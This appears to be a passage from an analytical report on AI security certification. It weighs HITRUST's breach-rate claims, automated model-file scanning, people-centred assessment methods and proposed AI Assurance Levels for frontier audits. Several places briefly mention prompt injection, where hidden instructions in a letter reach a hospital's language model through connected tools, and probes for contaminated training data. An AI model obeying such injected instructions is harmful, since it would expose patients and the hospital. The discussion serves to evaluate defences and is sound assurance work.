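For the third pilot, AI Risk Scanning, the team replaced much of the form with repeatable automated checks. On one openly available language model, the software allowed only file types that can't run hidden code and compared each file's hash with the expected value. It blocked an unsafe file and caught another in which the testers had changed a single byte. Further probes looked for signs of contaminated training data. Nathanson and colleagues treat these results as a guide to what to investigate, not as grounds for certification.

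Two assessors who ran these checks with the same settings should get the same answer, which is an improvement on a questionnaire. But the checks require the model's files, so the hospital couldn't run them on its language model, though the supplier could. The checks also don't cover the tools and documents connected to a model, and the hostile letter comes in through those connections.

Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University prototyped an assessment method centred on people. It includes a table of responsibilities, interview questions for everyone involved in a system, a scale for rating the system's practices and results, and a template for the final report. They tried it on a private company's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. They report early evidence that the method is usable and finds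 problems specific to each system.

Kim and colleagues carried out both trial assessments themselves, so the trials provide little evidence of how outside assessors would do. They rely on the "widely accepted premise" that process shapes behaviour. They don't claim that a better process causes better results, which they say would take long studies in several fields to prove. The premise is plausible, and every certificate for a management system depends on it.

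HITRUST has far more assessments to learn from, because assessment firms submit all of them to HITRUST for review. According to its *Trust Report 2026*, HITRUST sent back 14.2% of submissions at the first check in 2025. It opened an average of 15.8 queries per r2, its largest assessment. Across all assessment types, 16% of queries were about requirements that assessors had marked as not applicable. The share of assessments with problems serious enough for a special review fell from 11.8% in 2021 to 0.9% in 2025.

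These figures show that a second review finds mistakes, which is a good reason to have one. HITRUST reports no trial in which two firms independently assessed the same system, so the figures don't show how often two firms would agree. In the closest comparison, a HITRUST quality team repeats some of the reviews done by HITRUST staff. The team had no concerns about 93% of the reviews it repeated in 2025, but both reviewers start from the same submitted evidence.

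### HITRUST's 99.4%

HITRUST promotes its AI certification by stating that 99.4% of its certified environments reported no breaches over the past two years. The figure originated in its first Trust Report (HITRUST, 2024), which gave a breach rate of 0.64%. The latest report gives breach-free rates of 99.36% for both 2022 and 2023, 99.41% for 2024 and 99.62% for 2025.

HITRUST launched its AI certificates in November 2024, so the years behind the 99.4% figure include few if any of them. The latest report covers 2025 but has no separate rate for AI-certified systems. Customers can reasonably take the figure as a sign of how HITRUST's ordinary certificates have done, but it isn't evidence that the AI requirements prevent attacks on AI.

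HITRUST says that only 0.56% of certified environments reported a breach over four years, but this figure is the average of the four yearly rates. If 0.56% report a breach each year, an environment that stayed certified for all four years would have roughly a 2.2% chance of reporting at least one, which is still low but about four times the advertised rate.

HITRUST counts a breach only if someone discovers it in the certified environment and HITRUST hears about it. Certified organisations are contractually required to report breaches, assessors ask about them a year into a two-year r2 certificate, and HITRUST monitors public sources. This is probably more than most certifiers do. But the count excludes breaches elsewhere in the same company and those that nobody has noticed. HITRUST's report cites IBM's finding that healthcare breaches take an average of 279 days to identify, so some that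 began in late 2025 had probably not been discovered when HITRUST calculated that year's rate.

HITRUST compares its rate with surveys in which 40% to 47% of companies reported a breach, but the groups aren't comparable. The British government's survey found that 43% of businesses had experienced a breach or attack in the past year, including unsuccessful attacks. KPMG surveyed security leaders at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. Each survey covers whole companies, while HITRUST counts only breaches in the part of a company that it certified, which might be a single product.

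The companies that seek certification also differ from the rest. They can afford an assessment, and many have customers who insist on good security. HITRUST then refuses a certificate to those that score too low. Such a group would probably have a low breach rate even if the assessment changed nothing.

HITRUST has a better comparison for healthcare, because American healthcare organisations must report breaches of patient data to the government. HITRUST counts 710 entries in the public list for 2025 and reports that none of the 50 largest happened in an environment it had certified. The strength of this evidence depends on how much of American healthcare HITRUST certifies, which its report doesn't give. If certified environments were 2% of those at risk and no safer than the others, there would still be a 36% chance that none of the 50 largest breaches happened in one. If they were 10%,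 the chance would be about 0.5%. HITRUST could make this evidence much stronger by publishing that share and checking all 710 entries.

A still better test would compare organisations that barely passed with those that barely failed, since the two groups are probably much alike apart from the certificate. HITRUST has the scores of both and could compare their breaches over the following years. It would have to follow the organisations that failed, because its reporting duty covers certified environments. It would also need many organisations in each group. At the 2025 rate, 1,000 certified environments would have only about four breaches a year, and a difference between six breaches and four could easily be chance.

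This comparison would show whether a certificate makes a difference near the pass mark, but not how much an organisation gained by preparing for the assessment, because both groups prepared. To measure that, researchers would need to include similar organisations that had never applied.

### What breaches at certified organisations could teach

HITRUST's rate for 2025 implies that 0.38% of HITRUST-certified environments reported a breach, but its report doesn't describe any of these cases. Customers would learn more from the details than from the rate. If the attacker came in through a control that the assessor had passed, the assessment was probably too weak or out of date. If the attacker used a method that no requirement covers, the framework needs a new requirement. If the breach began at a supplier, customers would need to know whether the organisation had inherited the supplier's result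 or left that part out of the assessment.

The same details matter when interpreting a reported breach at a certified AI company. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages AI, so a stolen database doesn't by itself show that the certifier made a mistake. A successful injection against an agent with an AIUC-1 certificate would be much more embarrassing for AIUC, because it tests agents against such attacks.

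Research on incidents can't yet show whether certified systems are more secure. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) compares 480 AI incidents from 2020 to 2026 with nine provisions of the EU AI Act, NIST's framework and Europe's data protection law. Compliance with the AI Act was 17 times higher in incidents that the organisation had detected itself. Good monitoring may well help organisations comply, but according to the paper, selection bias could explain the difference. The study also examines only cases in which something went wrong, so it can't show how many incidents compliance prevented.

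Experts seem to agree that the missing information matters. In Gekker, Steratore and colleagues' *AI Security Priorities* (2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked sharing incident reports second in importance among the field's priorities, and protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits, and the paper discloses that the company could profit from the recommendations. The high ranking of incident sharing is harder to attribute to that interest, since the reports could also show that audits don't work.

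### Stating how much the assessor could see

A certificate would be easier to interpret if it stated how much the assessor could examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for companies whose AI is no more than a year behind the best available. The levels describe how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions, and they depend largely on the auditor's access.

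At the lowest level, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions are mostly limited to a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier companies. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential information, take less on trust and examine risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to reach this level soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

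Most outside assessments today use public information and publicly available products. When a company allows more access, it usually sets the terms in a private contract, and it can influence the assessment's timing, its scope and whether the results are published. Two reports might both include the finding that an "independent assessor found no serious weaknesses", even though one assessor had read the training records and interviewed staff while the other had only used the public product. A stated level of access would let readers tell the two apart.

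The levels are for the company that makes the hospital's language model, but the hospital's report could use the same idea. The hospital's assessor can read the portal's settings and logs, but may have only a certificate from the model company. If the hospital's report gave a level for each part, the neighbouring clinic would see that the assessor had examined the portal closely and taken the language model largely on trust.

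A level does not show how secure the auditor found the company to be. An auditor with deep access could conclude that a company's security is poor, and one with little access could happen to be right that it is excellent. Audit findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want them to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, which would cover a supplier that replaces its model the month after an audit. They also suggest a body to oversee auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation. Such a body could send two firms to assess the same system and publish how often they agreed.

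Some of the paper's many contributors are from AIUC and other organisations that assess AI systems, so they stand to gain from more auditing. They also admit that half of the proposed levels cannot yet be achieved, which counts in their favour because it limits what anyone can honestly sell today.

### The case for imperfect certificates

An assessment can improve security even if nobody can measure its effect on breaches, because it makes organisations find and fix specific faults. HITRUST attaches a corrective action plan to a requirement when a certified organisation still has a weakness there. In 2025, 56% of its assessments had at least one such plan, down from 65% in 2024. One of the most common reasons was that organisations hadn't regularly reviewed who had access to their systems. A hospital that does this review may find that a former employee can still open patient records, and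 remove the account.

Organisations that come back for another assessment also need fewer corrections.

| HITRUST assessment | Average corrective plans, all customers | Average corrective plans, returning customers |
|---|---|---|
| e1 (smallest) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| i1 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| r2 (largest) | 7.2 | 6.4 |

Lasting improvements from assessments could explain this difference. So could weaker organisations giving up after their first certificate, or the others learning what assessors look for. HITRUST could separate these explanations by following the same organisations from one assessment to the next. I1 customers show the largest difference, and at least some of it probably came from actual repairs.

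An imperfect certificate is also often better than the alternative. Without one, the clinic would probably have to rely on a questionnaire it couldn't check. An outside assessor at least looks at the settings and logs, and HITRUST's queries about requirements marked "not applicable" show that checking turns up self-serving or careless answers.

The strongest objection to certification is that it can discourage people from looking for weaknesses. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* warns that organisations which concentrate on compliance can get a false sense of security and overlook weaknesses that the standard doesn't mention. A clinic that sees the certificate might not ask how the assistant handles hidden instructions, even if it would have asked before. Whether certification improves security overall depends on how many faults it leads organisations to fix and how many questions it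 discourages customers from asking, but there are published figures only for the faults.
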